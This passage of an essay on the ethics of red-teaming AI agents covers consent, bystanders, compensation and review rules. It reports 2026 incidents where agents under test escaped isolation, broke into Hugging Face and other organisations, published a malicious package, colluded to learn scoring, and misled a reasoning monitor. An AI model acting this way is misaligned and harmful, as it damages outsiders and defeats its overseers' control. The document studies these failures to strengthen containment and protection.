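CAIDA objects that Finn and Jakobsson treat consent as all or nothing. People who know a researcher will watch them for the next hour will probably behave differently, but it is less clear that they would keep this up for a year. Researchers could measure this by telling one group to expect a fake email this week and another to expect one at some point in the next six months. If the second group clicks about as often in its fifth month as people do in real attacks, researchers would gain little by keeping the test secret.

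Finn later took a more cautious position. In *Ethics and Phishing Experiments* (2018), he and the bioethicist David Resnik argued that such experiments can be ethical without informed consent if researchers minimise the risks, protect privacy, let people opt out before the experiment begins and debrief them at the end. The opt-out is important because it lets anyone who strongly objects avoid the test, and the experiment loses little realism if people don't know when the email will come or what it will look like.

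### An employer's permission is not the employee's

Many companies send fake phishing emails to their own staff, usually without any ethics review. Commenters on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) disagreed about what makes this acceptable. One wrote that employees have not consented to such tests, though he found them merely annoying. Another replied that someone senior will have authorised the exercise, and that employees have probably accepted terms of use that allow security monitoring.

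Authorisation matters because somebody inside the company then knows about the test and can stop it. The company can also decide how to use its computers and its employees' working time. But an employee who accepts security monitoring has agreed that her employer may watch for attacks, and it is hard to read this as agreement to be lied to or to become part of a published study. Even if the terms clearly covered both, she would have had to accept them to get the job.

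An employer may also misjudge what its staff will tolerate. In December 2020 the web company GoDaddy emailed employees about a $650 Christmas bonus, and those who responded learned that they had failed a phishing test. The company apologised after a public outcry. The email was realistic, since criminals use such lures, and the company had every right to use its own email system, but any employees who had started planning how to use the money were still let down.

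Employees may also defer to their superiors, which makes them easy to deceive and makes it hard for them to complain. Jagatic and colleagues cite an exercise at the US military academy at West Point in which 80 per cent of 400 cadets followed a link about their grades from a fictitious colonel. Cadets who objected to the test would have had to complain to senior officers.

### Ten employees who were told nothing

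Suppose the company in the example campaign had let its 40 red-teamers attack the agents of ten real employees, without telling those employees, instead of recruiting ten role-players. Management has given permission, and the red-teamers can reach the employees' actual calendars, notes and letters. The table applies the five conditions to this test and to a narrower one that a board might approve.

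| Condition | The test as described | A narrower test |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Strangers read private mail, and attacks can disrupt real work | One attack, written in advance, cancels an invented meeting |
| Impracticable without a waiver | Recruited role-players could answer most of the questions | The company asks only what unprepared employees notice |
| Identifiable information | Red-teamers see names and letters they don't need | The attack exposes no mail, and a code replaces each name in the results |
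| Rights and welfare | Managers may learn whom the attack fooled | Managers never see individual results, and employees can opt out |
| Explanation afterwards | Employees wait until the two weeks end | Employees hear the same day |

The test as described fails on risk because the red-teamers choose their own attacks. Suppose each attack has only a 1 per cent chance of causing an employee real trouble at work, such as a lost customer. If each of the ten employees faces 20 attacks in two weeks, each has an 18 per cent chance of such trouble, and the chance that it happens to at least one of them is 87 per cent. A board could hardly treat that as an ordinary risk of office work. It also can't assess whatever attacks 40 people will think of in the way it could assess a single attack whose text and effects it had seen.

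The second condition is just as hard to meet. As with the role-players, the company needs people who don't know about the attacks only to learn what users notice, and even then it could warn all its staff well in advance. The notice might read:

> Between March and August, our security team may stage a problem with your office agent. We won't say when. It will not involve your pay, your job, your health or your family, and nobody outside the team will read your mail. We will explain it to you the same day, and no manager will learn how you responded. If you would rather not take part, you can tell the staff representative by 20 February, and she will not tell your manager.

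A notice like this isn't informed consent, since an employee who doesn't reply may not have read it. The board would still have to grant a waiver, though a much narrower one. The same-day explanation is also essential here, even if one shares Finn and Jakobsson's doubts about debriefing. An employee whose meeting has vanished needs to know that she didn't delete it, while someone who ignored a fake email may be no worse off for never hearing about it.

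The company might worry that the people who opt out are unusual and will distort the result, but it can work out how much this matters. If 40 of 400 employees opt out and 30 per cent of a large random sample of the rest fail to notice the staged problem, then, apart from sampling error, the figure for the whole staff must lie between about 27 per cent (if everyone who opted out would have noticed) and 37 per cent (if none of them would). A company deciding whether to improve its warnings would probably make the same decision in either case.

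## What is owed to outsiders when a test reaches the real world?

The hotel receptionist in the example campaign has no link to the company running the test, unlike an employee who is not told about it. The agent emailed him to ask for a guest's card details, and the company may not know that he exists. In 2026, tests of AI agents also reached several organisations that had no link to the testers, and the effects on some of them were much worse than a puzzling email.

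### Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's platform, where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI reports that they ran their own commands on 41 of the platform's data-processing servers, took internal passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of source code. They also copied a private file from a user's account.

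Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days and stopped it. When it announced the break-in on 16 July, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it still did not know whose agents were responsible. By then it had informed the police, brought in outside specialists and rebuilt the affected machines, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI connected the attack to its test and told Hugging Face.

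OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to a hacking test and decided they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) offered Hugging Face a joint investigation and a place in a programme that gives security teams access to its models for defensive work. That access would be useful to Hugging Face, whose analysts had first tried commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the attack logs because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The statement does not mention payment. Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration.

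The agents also used leaked passwords to enter four accounts on four other services. OpenAI said on 28 July that it was notifying the owners of those services. The account holders may therefore have depended on the services to tell them.

Three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying why the agents behaved as they did. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they report that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored. The researchers did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to put things right, so their findings don't establish whether OpenAI treated the victims well.

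State officials have pressed OpenAI harder. In August, according to CyberScoop, 15 attorneys general asked for more details and Alabama's issued a subpoena.

### The organisations Anthropic had to find

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes how Claude models had broken into three organisations during exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

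One victim shared its name with the invented company the model was supposed to attack. The model took passwords and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another test, a model uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the remaining case, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

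Anthropic identified all three incidents on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had noticed nothing, and it began working with them on repairs while still trying to contact the third. The earliest incident dated from April, so one organisation had gone about three months or more without knowing.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, that its first search had also missed. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model gained administrator access to an organisation's system, changed account settings and read personal information about one individual. Anthropic said in its September report that it had notified all affected parties. It is unclear whether these included that individual or the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the package.

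### A false tip about a murder

The case most like ordinary office work involved no hacking exercise. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

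Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The site had marked the tip as spam, so it probably misled nobody. The police still called the delay unacceptable, and in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) they point out that these cases "involve real victims, grieving families". Anthropic gave the police an explanation.

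Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published a wider report on unintended actions by its models on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In one case, a model submitted forms to a government site when it should have stopped before that step. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### What automated tests show about red teaming

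Most of these tests had no human red-teamers. People wrote the tasks, and software started the agents and scored them. The worst damage came from exercises that told a model to break into something, often with its usual safeguards switched off. An office agent that books travel will rarely do comparable damage.

The cases are still relevant because the harm to an outsider depends on what the agent can do with its tools. An email account or a browser works the same way whether a person or an automated test prompts the agent, and a red-teamer is trying to make the agent misuse it. In *Agents of Chaos*, one persuasive message from a person was enough to cause the mass emailing. The false murder tip came from a cheap model that was doing a routine task and had access to a web form.

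Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A red-teaming campaign would probably produce them at a higher rate, because red-teamers look for failures and repeat what works. If the 40 red-teamers in the example campaign each made 50 attempts a day for ten days, they would make 20,000 attempts. At the 3.4 per cent success rate of Gray Swan's 2025 contest on agents, 680 of those would succeed. If one in a hundred successful attacks reached a stranger, about seven people would hear from the agent.

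### Why research ethics overlooks bystanders

Under the Common Rule, an ethics board checks that researchers have minimised the risks to subjects. The receptionist is not a subject, because the company isn't trying to learn anything about him. If it had written to him to see how he would respond, a board would have had to consider his welfare. The rule therefore gives bystanders less protection than subjects, even when both receive the same email. It gives organisations none, because it covers only living individuals.

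The US Department of Homeland Security's 2012 Menlo Report was an attempt to fill this gap for research on computers and networks. Someone who studies a network of hijacked computers, for example, can affect thousands of owners without meeting any of them. The report keeps the three Belmont principles and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest. It extends respect for persons to people whom the research affects but doesn't target. Researchers who follow it identify everyone with a stake in the work and plan in advance how to limit any harm that occurs. But the guidance isn't legally binding, and it doesn't settle how soon to notify people or what to pay them.

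In 2021 the federal office that oversees the Common Rule held a workshop on whether ethics boards should review the risks research poses to third parties. For example, if a trial asks people with HIV to pause their treatment, their partners may become infected. A board is well placed to spot such a risk because it sees the plan before the study starts. The main argument against giving boards this job is that nearly every study affects someone outside it, so boards could end up judging research by its effects on society as a whole.

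Boards can limit their review to harm that the study's own procedures cause. Harm from an email sent by an agent under test would count, but harm from a criminal's later use of the published findings would not. The Common Rule already sets a similar limit by excluding the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings from the risks that boards consider.

Bystanders can't refuse to take part, so the organiser has to keep the test from reaching them by containing it and using simulated recipients. They also can't protect themselves from a test they don't know about, so the organiser has to monitor it and tell them when something goes wrong. Because they receive no fee and may never use the product, the organiser has no good reason to leave them with any losses. The table compares these duties with what the two companies have announced.

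| Duty | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the test contained | No internet access by default for hacking tests, and a check before each one | Connections only to approved destinations, with two separate layers of network isolation |
| Prefer simulated recipients | Prompts that state which targets are in scope | No specific change |
| Watch live | Software that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person | Alerts within 30 minutes as a goal, and a pause if staff can't rule out a problem in the next 30 |
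| Notify quickly | No deadline | Notification "where appropriate", with no deadline |
| Repair or compensate | Help with repairs in the July cases, but no general promise | Help for Hugging Face, but no general promise |

### Keep the test contained

Organisers object that containment makes tests slower and less realistic. OpenAI acknowledged that its emergency controls slowed research. Testing an agent without internet access also can't show how it copes with the real internet. The company in the example campaign makes a similar objection because it found that attacks on a simulated account missed too many weaknesses.

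The organiser usually learns what it needs when the agent tries to act. If the agent tries to send an email that leaks a customer's file, the attack has worked, whether or not the mail system delivers the message. An organiser can therefore let real material reach the agent but block what the agent sends out. This is harder when the test depends on an outsider's reply, but simulated recipients can supply one.

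Anthropic's cases show that an organiser can't assume its test is sealed. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now wants evaluators to have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real test starts. It also wants prompts to give instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of claims such as "You do not have internet access", which may turn out to be false.

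Impossible tasks also put outsiders at risk. In the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Agents that can't succeed within the rules look for a way round them, and red-teamers with a bonus at stake may do the same. An organiser should check that every target it pays for can be reached within the test.

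### Prefer simulated recipients

Simulated recipients may change how the agent behaves. Anthropic re-created one of its incidents in a simulation and found that Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time, but only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world. A simulation will exaggerate the danger if models are more reckless when they think nothing is real, but models that suspect a test could also behave unusually well.

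A campaign can avoid much of this problem by using people instead of software to simulate recipients. The company can hire a few role-players, who sign a consent form and are paid a fee, to answer email as hotel clerks, suppliers and customers at addresses on internet domains that it owns. Because humans would write the replies, the agent would have little to tell the role-players apart from strangers. This doesn't fully answer the realism objection, since hired clerks may be more patient or more suspicious than real ones, but the company can accept that inaccuracy because it is only testing the agent.

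Organisers also need to check the names they invent. One of Anthropic's incidents began because a fictional company had the same name as a real website, but Anthropic's published guidance for evaluators doesn't include a check for such matches. A search takes a few minutes, and organisers can register the matching domain if it is available.

### Watch live

Reviewing only a sample of test transcripts after the fact, as Anthropic had generally done, misses rare events and finds the rest too late. If reviewers had read a random 1 per cent of the 141,006 runs, they would have had about a 6 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the six harmful ones. Security researcher Charlie Eriksen, quoted in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026), found the apparent lack of real-time monitoring concerning.

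Live monitoring costs money and may still be too slow. Under OpenAI's new targets, staff could receive an alert after 30 minutes and take another 30 to decide. That adds up to an hour, which is as long as the harmful package was online. Because an email arrives within seconds, the organiser of a test whose agent can write to strangers has to check each risky action before it takes effect, as Anthropic's new blocking software does. In Anthropic's tests, it reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the package incident because the model's insistence that its surroundings were simulated misled the monitor too.

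The person who sees the alert also needs to be able to stop the test. OpenAI's staff investigated the 27 June alert and let the evaluation continue. The simplest remedy is a rule that the test pauses unless someone can explain the alert, so nobody has to justify an interruption to a busy research team.

### Notify quickly

The table shows where the time went in four of these cases.

| Case | Harm began | Organiser found out | Organiser told the victims |
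|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Earliest of Anthropic's three July cases | April | 24 July | 27 July, or later if it was the third organisation |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | By September |
| False murder tip | 18 July | Not public | 7 October |

Where both dates are known, most of the delay in notifying outsiders came before the organiser discovered the harm. A promise to notify people within three days of discovery would have changed little for the organisation that Anthropic's model entered in January. A deadline is useful only when combined with monitoring that finds the harm.

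Organisers may want to keep quiet because an early warning could reveal a weakness they haven't yet fixed. That is a good reason to delay publication, but they can still tell a victim what happened, as they can a role-player, without explaining how the attack worked. An organisation needs to know that someone has its passwords so that it can change them, and a private message is enough. Anthropic protected the organisations it told by not publishing their names.

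An early notice may also be wrong. In July Anthropic said the break-ins were closer to an operational failure than a fault in its models, and in September it withdrew that judgement after a fuller investigation. The reasonable course is to send the known facts at once, label them as preliminary and correct them later. Waiting two months for a complete account would have left the victims with stolen passwords still in use.

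Some contacts, such as a blank calendar invitation that the recipient has probably deleted, are so trivial that a notice would cause more trouble than the original message. But the organiser should write to anyone the agent asked to do something, anyone it made a claim about, and anyone whose information it exposed or whose property it changed. This applies to the murder tip even though the site treated it as spam, because the company that caused the problem is badly placed to judge how much it matters to detectives or to the victim's family.

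The law may not require an organiser to disclose an incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to the internal model that did most of the damage. A campaign should therefore write its own deadline for disclosure into its plan, such as 24 hours from discovery.

### Repair or compensate

The Common Rule doesn't require researchers to compensate even participants for harm, though in riskier studies they must say whether compensation is available. A bystander has a stronger claim than a participant, because he never accepted the risk in return for a fee or out of interest.

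A company that tests an agent should compensate the outsiders harmed by the test, because otherwise they bear the costs themselves. A duty to pay also gives the company a reason to spend money on containment first. The best argument against this duty is that it would discourage testing. Red teaming protects a product's future users, and a company that faces open-ended claims from everyone its agent bothers may test less and leave weaknesses for criminals to find. The public benefit of testing might justify sharing the cost with customers through the product's price, but it can't justify leaving the cost with people who happened to be in the agent's address book.

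Outsiders sometimes need practical help more than money. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and its staff worked around the clock, so OpenAI's technical help was useful. A small business with no security team would need the organiser to do the repairs or pay someone else to do them. Someone whose personal information a model has read needs to know what it read and to have the copies deleted.

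Outsiders also shouldn't have to work out which company is at fault. Eriksen asked who is ultimately responsible when an agent causes harm, and in Anthropic's cases the candidates included the developer and the company that built the tests. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The organiser should approach compensation the same way, and can pay the victim before settling with its contractors.

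### The live email account in the example campaign

The company can keep its live account and still control what mail leaves it. Mail from outside can come in as usual. Outgoing mail would go unchecked only to the ten role-players and to addresses the company runs, where hired people answer as a hotel, an airline and several suppliers. The mail system would hold all other outgoing mail for a member of staff to read.

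Suppose the agent sends 300 messages a day and 95 per cent go to addresses on the list. That leaves 15 a day to check, which takes half an hour at two minutes each. A role-player waiting for a reply will sometimes notice the delay, but she already knows that the study may include problems. She has also agreed that people she doesn't know may read her study account, so the checking reduces her privacy only a little further.

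The check will not be perfect. Over ten days the reviewer would read 150 held messages. If 15 are harmful and she has a one in twenty chance of missing each of those, there is a 54 per cent chance that at least one is sent. The company therefore needs a plan for notifying and compensating people even if its staff work carefully.

In the campaign as first described, the message to the receptionist has already gone. An apology by email would look like another scam, especially if it mentioned card details. Someone from the company should telephone the hotel's public number, ask for him or his manager, and direct them to a notice on the company's own website that confirms the story. The caller should ask for no information. She might say:

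> During a test, our AI agent sent you an email asking for a guest's card details. It should never have reached you. Please don't reply to it. If you have already replied, we will delete what you sent, tell the guest and pay for a replacement card. We would also like to pay you $50 for your time, and you don't have to sign anything to receive it.

If he did reply, the guest is another bystander, and the company should contact her directly if it can, because the hotel may be too embarrassed to tell her. The company should then stop the agent from writing to any address it finds in a document until the staff understand how the message got through.

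The cost of compensating outsiders need not be a serious obstacle. At $200 a day for ten days, the 40 red-teamers cost $80,000 before bonuses. Setting aside another 5 per cent would create a fund of $4,000, which could pay seven strangers $50 each and leave $3,650 for actual losses. A leaked customer database would cost far more, so the company needs either insurance against a leak or an agent that has no access to such a database.

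## Do existing rules require ethics review of red teaming?

The company in the example campaign probably has no legal duty to show an ethics board its plans for role-players and for strangers like the hotel receptionist. In the United States, the Common Rule requires a board's approval only if the project is research, involves human subjects, and isn't exempt. A federal agency must also conduct or support the project, or the institution must have chosen to follow the rule anyway. If any of these conditions isn't met, the rule doesn't require approval, even for distressing work.

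### Research or product testing?

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Testing and evaluation can count, so calling a campaign a test doesn't take it outside the rule. Whether a campaign is research depends on its aim. A company that checks whether its own office agent leaks email, so that it can fix the leak, is improving a product. If it also wants to learn how office workers in general misread attacks, that part is research, even if the company never publishes the results. A plan to publish is good evidence that the organiser is seeking generalizable knowledge.

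Companies sometimes argue that their projects fall outside research ethics because the projects only improve products. McKee replies that some recognised research doesn't try to generalise to a wider population either, such as an experiment showing that certain conditions are enough to produce an effect. McKee adds that AI companies say they want to make AI safe for humanity, which goes well beyond improving a product. The first reply is a reason to change the regulation's definition, but it doesn't alter what the regulation covers now. The second proves little, because a company with that mission can still run a project just to repair one product, such as a two-week test of an email tool.

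The definition also excludes operations that a federal agency has authorised in support of intelligence, defence or other national security missions. A military agency that red-teams an agent before using it may therefore not need a board's approval, even though it is publicly funded.

### Information about the attack or about the attacker?

Red-teamers count as human subjects only if the organiser obtains information about them, which was also the disputed point in the Linux study. When a red-teamer writes an email that makes an agent leak a file, the organiser learns about the agent by recording that the wording worked. It also learns about her if it records that she needed four attempts and two hours, and that people with her training usually need fewer. The same log can contain both facts, so whether she counts as a human subject depends on how the organiser plans to use it.

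*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied people at a 24-hour hacking contest on a university campus. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study. The researchers surveyed them about their experience and their trust in AI, recorded their conversations with an AI assistant, and analysed how well they used it. The university's review board approved the procedures, and participants gave informed consent. The other 54 competitors could work on the same challenges for just as long, but they were not human subjects because the researchers did not survey them or record their conversations.

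DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran a much larger contest from 2023 to 2025 for software that finds and repairs security flaws without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the seven finalists' systems and gave the teams a questionnaire, which one team answered by email and the others in meetings. The paper reached the opposite conclusion about its own work, stating that the work "does not involve human subjects" because the discussions were about technical methods and not personal or sensitive information.

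That conclusion is defensible, but the reason needs adjusting, because information can be about a person without being sensitive. Even a harmless fact, such as how many contests someone has entered, would count. The better argument is that the researchers wanted to know how the software worked, and that a team is not a living individual. Zhang and colleagues still recognised that readers could misinterpret the results in ways that damaged a team's reputation or finances, and as a precaution they gave all seven teams draft sections to check.

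Gray Swan's contest on prompt injection falls between these two cases. Dziemian and colleagues mostly analyse attacks and models, but they also report that the 50 most active entrants produced about 88 per cent of the activity, and that a different entrant supplied all the attacks in each of four groups that worked across several models. These findings describe people, though the paper doesn't name them. A board might reasonably treat them as background to a study of AI agents. That would be hard to justify for the Gray Swan contest that measured how much an AI agent helped each entrant to hack.

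McKee would avoid much of this argument by defining participants as people who "provide or contribute information to researchers". Every red-teamer would then count, which is attractive because vile text is just as hard to read when the data are about a machine. But the definition is so broad that it would also cover the engineers who answered questions about DARPA's contest, who had little need of a review board's protection. Researchers have a similar dispute about people who label data for AI systems, whose position is much like that of many paid red-teamers. The Association for Computational Linguistics, a professional body for language technology, distinguishes these annotators from human subjects in its checklist for authors, while others call the matter a grey area.

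People can also become subjects without interacting with a researcher, if the researcher studies private information that identifies them. This could matter in a live campaign. An organiser that only records that an agent leaked nine emails is studying the agent, but if it reads the emails and classifies what they reveal about the senders' health or money, the case for treating the senders as subjects is much stronger.

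### Who has to follow the rule?

The Common Rule binds federal agencies and the projects they support. According to McKee, virtually all American universities also apply it to human research that isn't federally funded. In those cases the duty comes from the university's own policy. A private company that funds its own campaign usually has no such duty, though Maryland requires all human research in the state to follow the federal regulations, whoever funds it.

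Research involving a university doesn't necessarily require review by its ethics board. In 2014 Adam Kramer of Facebook and two colleagues with ties to Cornell University published an experiment on almost 700,000 Facebook users. The company had changed how many positive and negative posts people saw, to find out whether emotions spread through the network. The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, because the policy listed research as a possible use of their information. Cornell decided that its board did not need to review the experiment, since Facebook had run it for internal purposes. The journal that published it later expressed concern about the lack of proper consent, but acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. A university could similarly decide that its board does not need to review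 a professor's analysis of a laboratory's red-teaming logs after the campaign.

Government involvement can make it unclear whether the federal rule covers a private contest. Staff from CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, commented on the scoring and scenarios of Gray Swan's injection contest, and Dziemian and colleagues shared the full data with them. Giving advice probably doesn't make a contest federally supported, but paying for it might, and so might having federal staff collect information about the entrants. The organiser needs to settle this with its partners before recruiting anyone. Federal money alone doesn't bring a contest under the rule. A US health research agency supported the analysis of DARPA's contest, which fell outside the rule because of the claim that it had no human subjects.

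### The exemption for benign behavioural interventions

Some studies that meet all the earlier conditions are still exempt. The exemption most relevant to red teaming covers what section 46.104 of the rule calls benign behavioural interventions. These must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect. The researcher must also have no reason to think that participants will find them offensive or embarrassing. The regulation gives playing an online game as an example. Participants must be adults who agree in advance, and researchers may collect only what participants say, write or enter, or recordings of them.

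Researchers must also protect participants' identities. They can record the data so that nobody can readily tell who took part, or show that disclosure would not damage anyone's job, finances or reputation, or expose them to legal liability. If they can do neither, a board must conduct a limited review of the privacy and confidentiality arrangements.

Deception rules out this exemption unless participants authorise it beforehand, knowing that they will be "unaware of or misled regarding" the study's nature or purposes. This gives researchers a practical reason to use Wendler and Miller's authorised deception. The word "unaware" helps with role-players because it also covers withholding information without lying.

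An exempt study can still go wrong, and researchers are poor judges of their own projects. Many universities therefore have someone outside the research team confirm that an exemption applies. If it doesn't, a minimal-risk study can often get expedited review, in which one experienced member of the review board decides instead of the full board.

### Three campaigns compared

The table applies these conditions to an internal company campaign, a public contest and a university study in the United States.

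| Condition | Company's internal campaign | Public contest with published results | University study with role-players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it research? | No, if the company only wants to repair its agent | Yes | Yes |
| Is the information about people? | Yes for what role-players notice, mostly no for attacks | Mostly no, unless the organiser studies the entrants | Yes |
| Does the rule bind the organiser? | Usually not | Depends on who pays and who runs it | Yes, at virtually all universities |
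| Could it be exempt? | Irrelevant unless the rule applies | Yes, if short and harmless | Yes for a short session, probably not for two weeks |
| Is review compulsory? | Usually not | Usually not | Yes, unless the study is exempt |

The example campaign belongs in the first column, though its ten role-players fit there awkwardly. The company wants to know what ordinary users notice, and it could easily publish the answer as a conference paper. If it planned to do so from the start, the role-players would be human subjects in research. Even then, the company would need a board's approval only if it had federal support, a university partner whose own policy applied, or an office in a state like Maryland. Otherwise, the woman with the missing meeting would have gone without the protection of a review because a company had recruited her instead of a university.

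In a contest, the exemption fits casual entrants better than committed ones. If the 50 most active people in the injection contest made 88 per cent of its roughly 272,000 attempts, they averaged about 4,800 each. At a minute per attempt, that is 80 hours, which is too long to count as brief. The remaining 414 averaged about 79 attempts, or an hour and 20 minutes. To run such a contest as an exempt study of its entrants, a university would have to cap their hours and leave out violent or sexual material, which some entrants would predictably find offensive.

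A university could fit a study of role-players into the exemption by making the study shorter and milder. The researchers might tell adults that part of the study's purpose is secret, then ask them to spend one hour using an office agent with an invented mailbox. The staged problem could be a cancelled meeting. The researchers would replace names with codes and destroy the key before analysing the data. The original two-week study would need a proper review because nobody could promise that the red-teamers' attacks would be harmless.

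### The United Kingdom and the European Union

British law requires ethics review for certain kinds of research on people, such as clinical trials of medicines, but not for all of it. Universities and public funders require review for much of the rest. A British company that pays for its own campaign is therefore in much the same position as an American one.

The European Union has no equivalent of the Common Rule for behavioural research either. Projects funded by Horizon Europe, its main research programme, go through an ethics check, and national rules differ. European data protection law, however, applies to companies as well as universities, whether or not they are doing research. It covers any information relating to an identifiable person. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case brought by Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant, that a candidate's exam answers are his personal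 data, partly because they reflect his knowledge and how he thinks.

If the organiser can identify a red-teamer, European law probably treats an attack she writes as information about her, even if an American board would call it information about the agent. She would then be entitled to know how the organiser uses it and to ask for a copy. But data protection law doesn't require review by an ethics board, and it does little for someone who can't sleep after a week of reading threats.

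### What workplace law adds

Many red-teamers are workers, and employers have duties to them whether or not anyone calls the campaign research. These duties vary widely between countries. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to remove recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Nightmares or guilt would seldom meet that standard. The act also does not cover genuine independent contractors, who do much of this work.

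British law is more useful because the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their employees' health, including mental health, as far as is reasonably practicable. Employers also have a duty to other people whom their business puts at risk, including contractors and perhaps contest entrants at home. They must assess the risks, and those with five or more employees must record the main findings. A British company that hires 40 people to attack an agent should therefore have a written record of how the work might harm them.

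The EU's 1989 directive on health and safety requires employers to protect workers in every aspect related to their work. Employers must also adapt work to the individual, partly to relieve monotony, which is a problem when red teamers send hundreds of slightly different phishing emails to the same agent.

Workplace law thus covers the people the Common Rule most easily misses, because it applies whether the data are about the worker or the machine. Its main weakness is that employers usually do the assessment themselves, and a safety inspector may not hear of a campaign until someone complains. It may also not cover volunteers and people competing for prizes, who may have no employer.

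### AI laws and official testing guidance

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, which includes red teaming. This requirement protects the public from the model but doesn't limit what testers read or how long they work. The act gives more protection to people who take part in real-world tests of certain high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, before those systems go on the market. Articles 60 and 61 require informed consent and let participants leave without giving a reason. The regulator must also approve the testing plan, but the plan counts as approved if the regulator doesn't reply within 30 days.

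The EU AI Act's provisions on real-world testing could protect a role-player who helps test a recruitment agent in a real office, but they cover high-risk systems, and most office agents that book travel are not high-risk. The provisions also don't fit red teaming well, because the act defines such testing as using a system for its intended purpose, while red-teamers try to make it do things it was not intended to do. The act keeps any ethics review that other laws require but does not add a new one.

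Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies that sign the safety chapter commit not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow conditions such as responsible disclosure. This commitment is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but it does not help testers who are upset by the work.

American guidance is weaker still. NIST's 2023 risk management framework says that evaluations involving human subjects should meet applicable requirements, including protection of those subjects. Because this covers only "applicable" requirements, it still depends on the Common Rule, which may not bind a company.

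### What researchers report

Actual practice is hard to measure because researchers may not report everything they did. McKee identified 838 papers with new human data at the AAAI and NeurIPS conferences between 2021 and 2023. Of these, 25.8 per cent reported independent ethics review and 24.6 per cent reported paying participants. The abstract gives "fewer than one out of every four" for review, consent and pay, although the figure for review is slightly above a quarter. These conferences took place before most work on AI agents, so the figures are a poor guide to red teaming today.

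Ethics review was mentioned in 53.6 per cent of the relevant NeurIPS papers but only 9.9 per cent of those at AAAI. NeurIPS had introduced a checklist in 2021 that asked authors about ethics approval and participants' pay, which may explain part of the gap. The conferences also attract different kinds of work, so the checklist can't explain all of it.

Recent papers still report ethics review unevenly. In *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) examined how AI is changing hacking contests, partly by interviewing three experienced players and organisers. A research ethics committee at the University of Warwick approved the interviews, and all three interviewees gave written consent. The researchers also removed details such as nationality and exact years of experience, because people in such a small community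 could recognise one another without names. Organisers who publish red-teamers' attacks face the same problem when readers could recognise a red-teamer's writing style.

*Agents of Chaos* put far more people in contact with far riskier software. Its ethics statement discusses the danger of powerful states and companies controlling AI, but not the twenty researchers who took part or the people whose emails the agents disclosed. This isn't evidence that Shapira and colleagues lacked approval, since an ethics statement may not mention a review board's decision. They may also have regarded the agents as the only subjects. That would be reasonable for most of the tests, but less so for the parts of the paper that describe how named people reacted when an agent exposed them or deleted their work.

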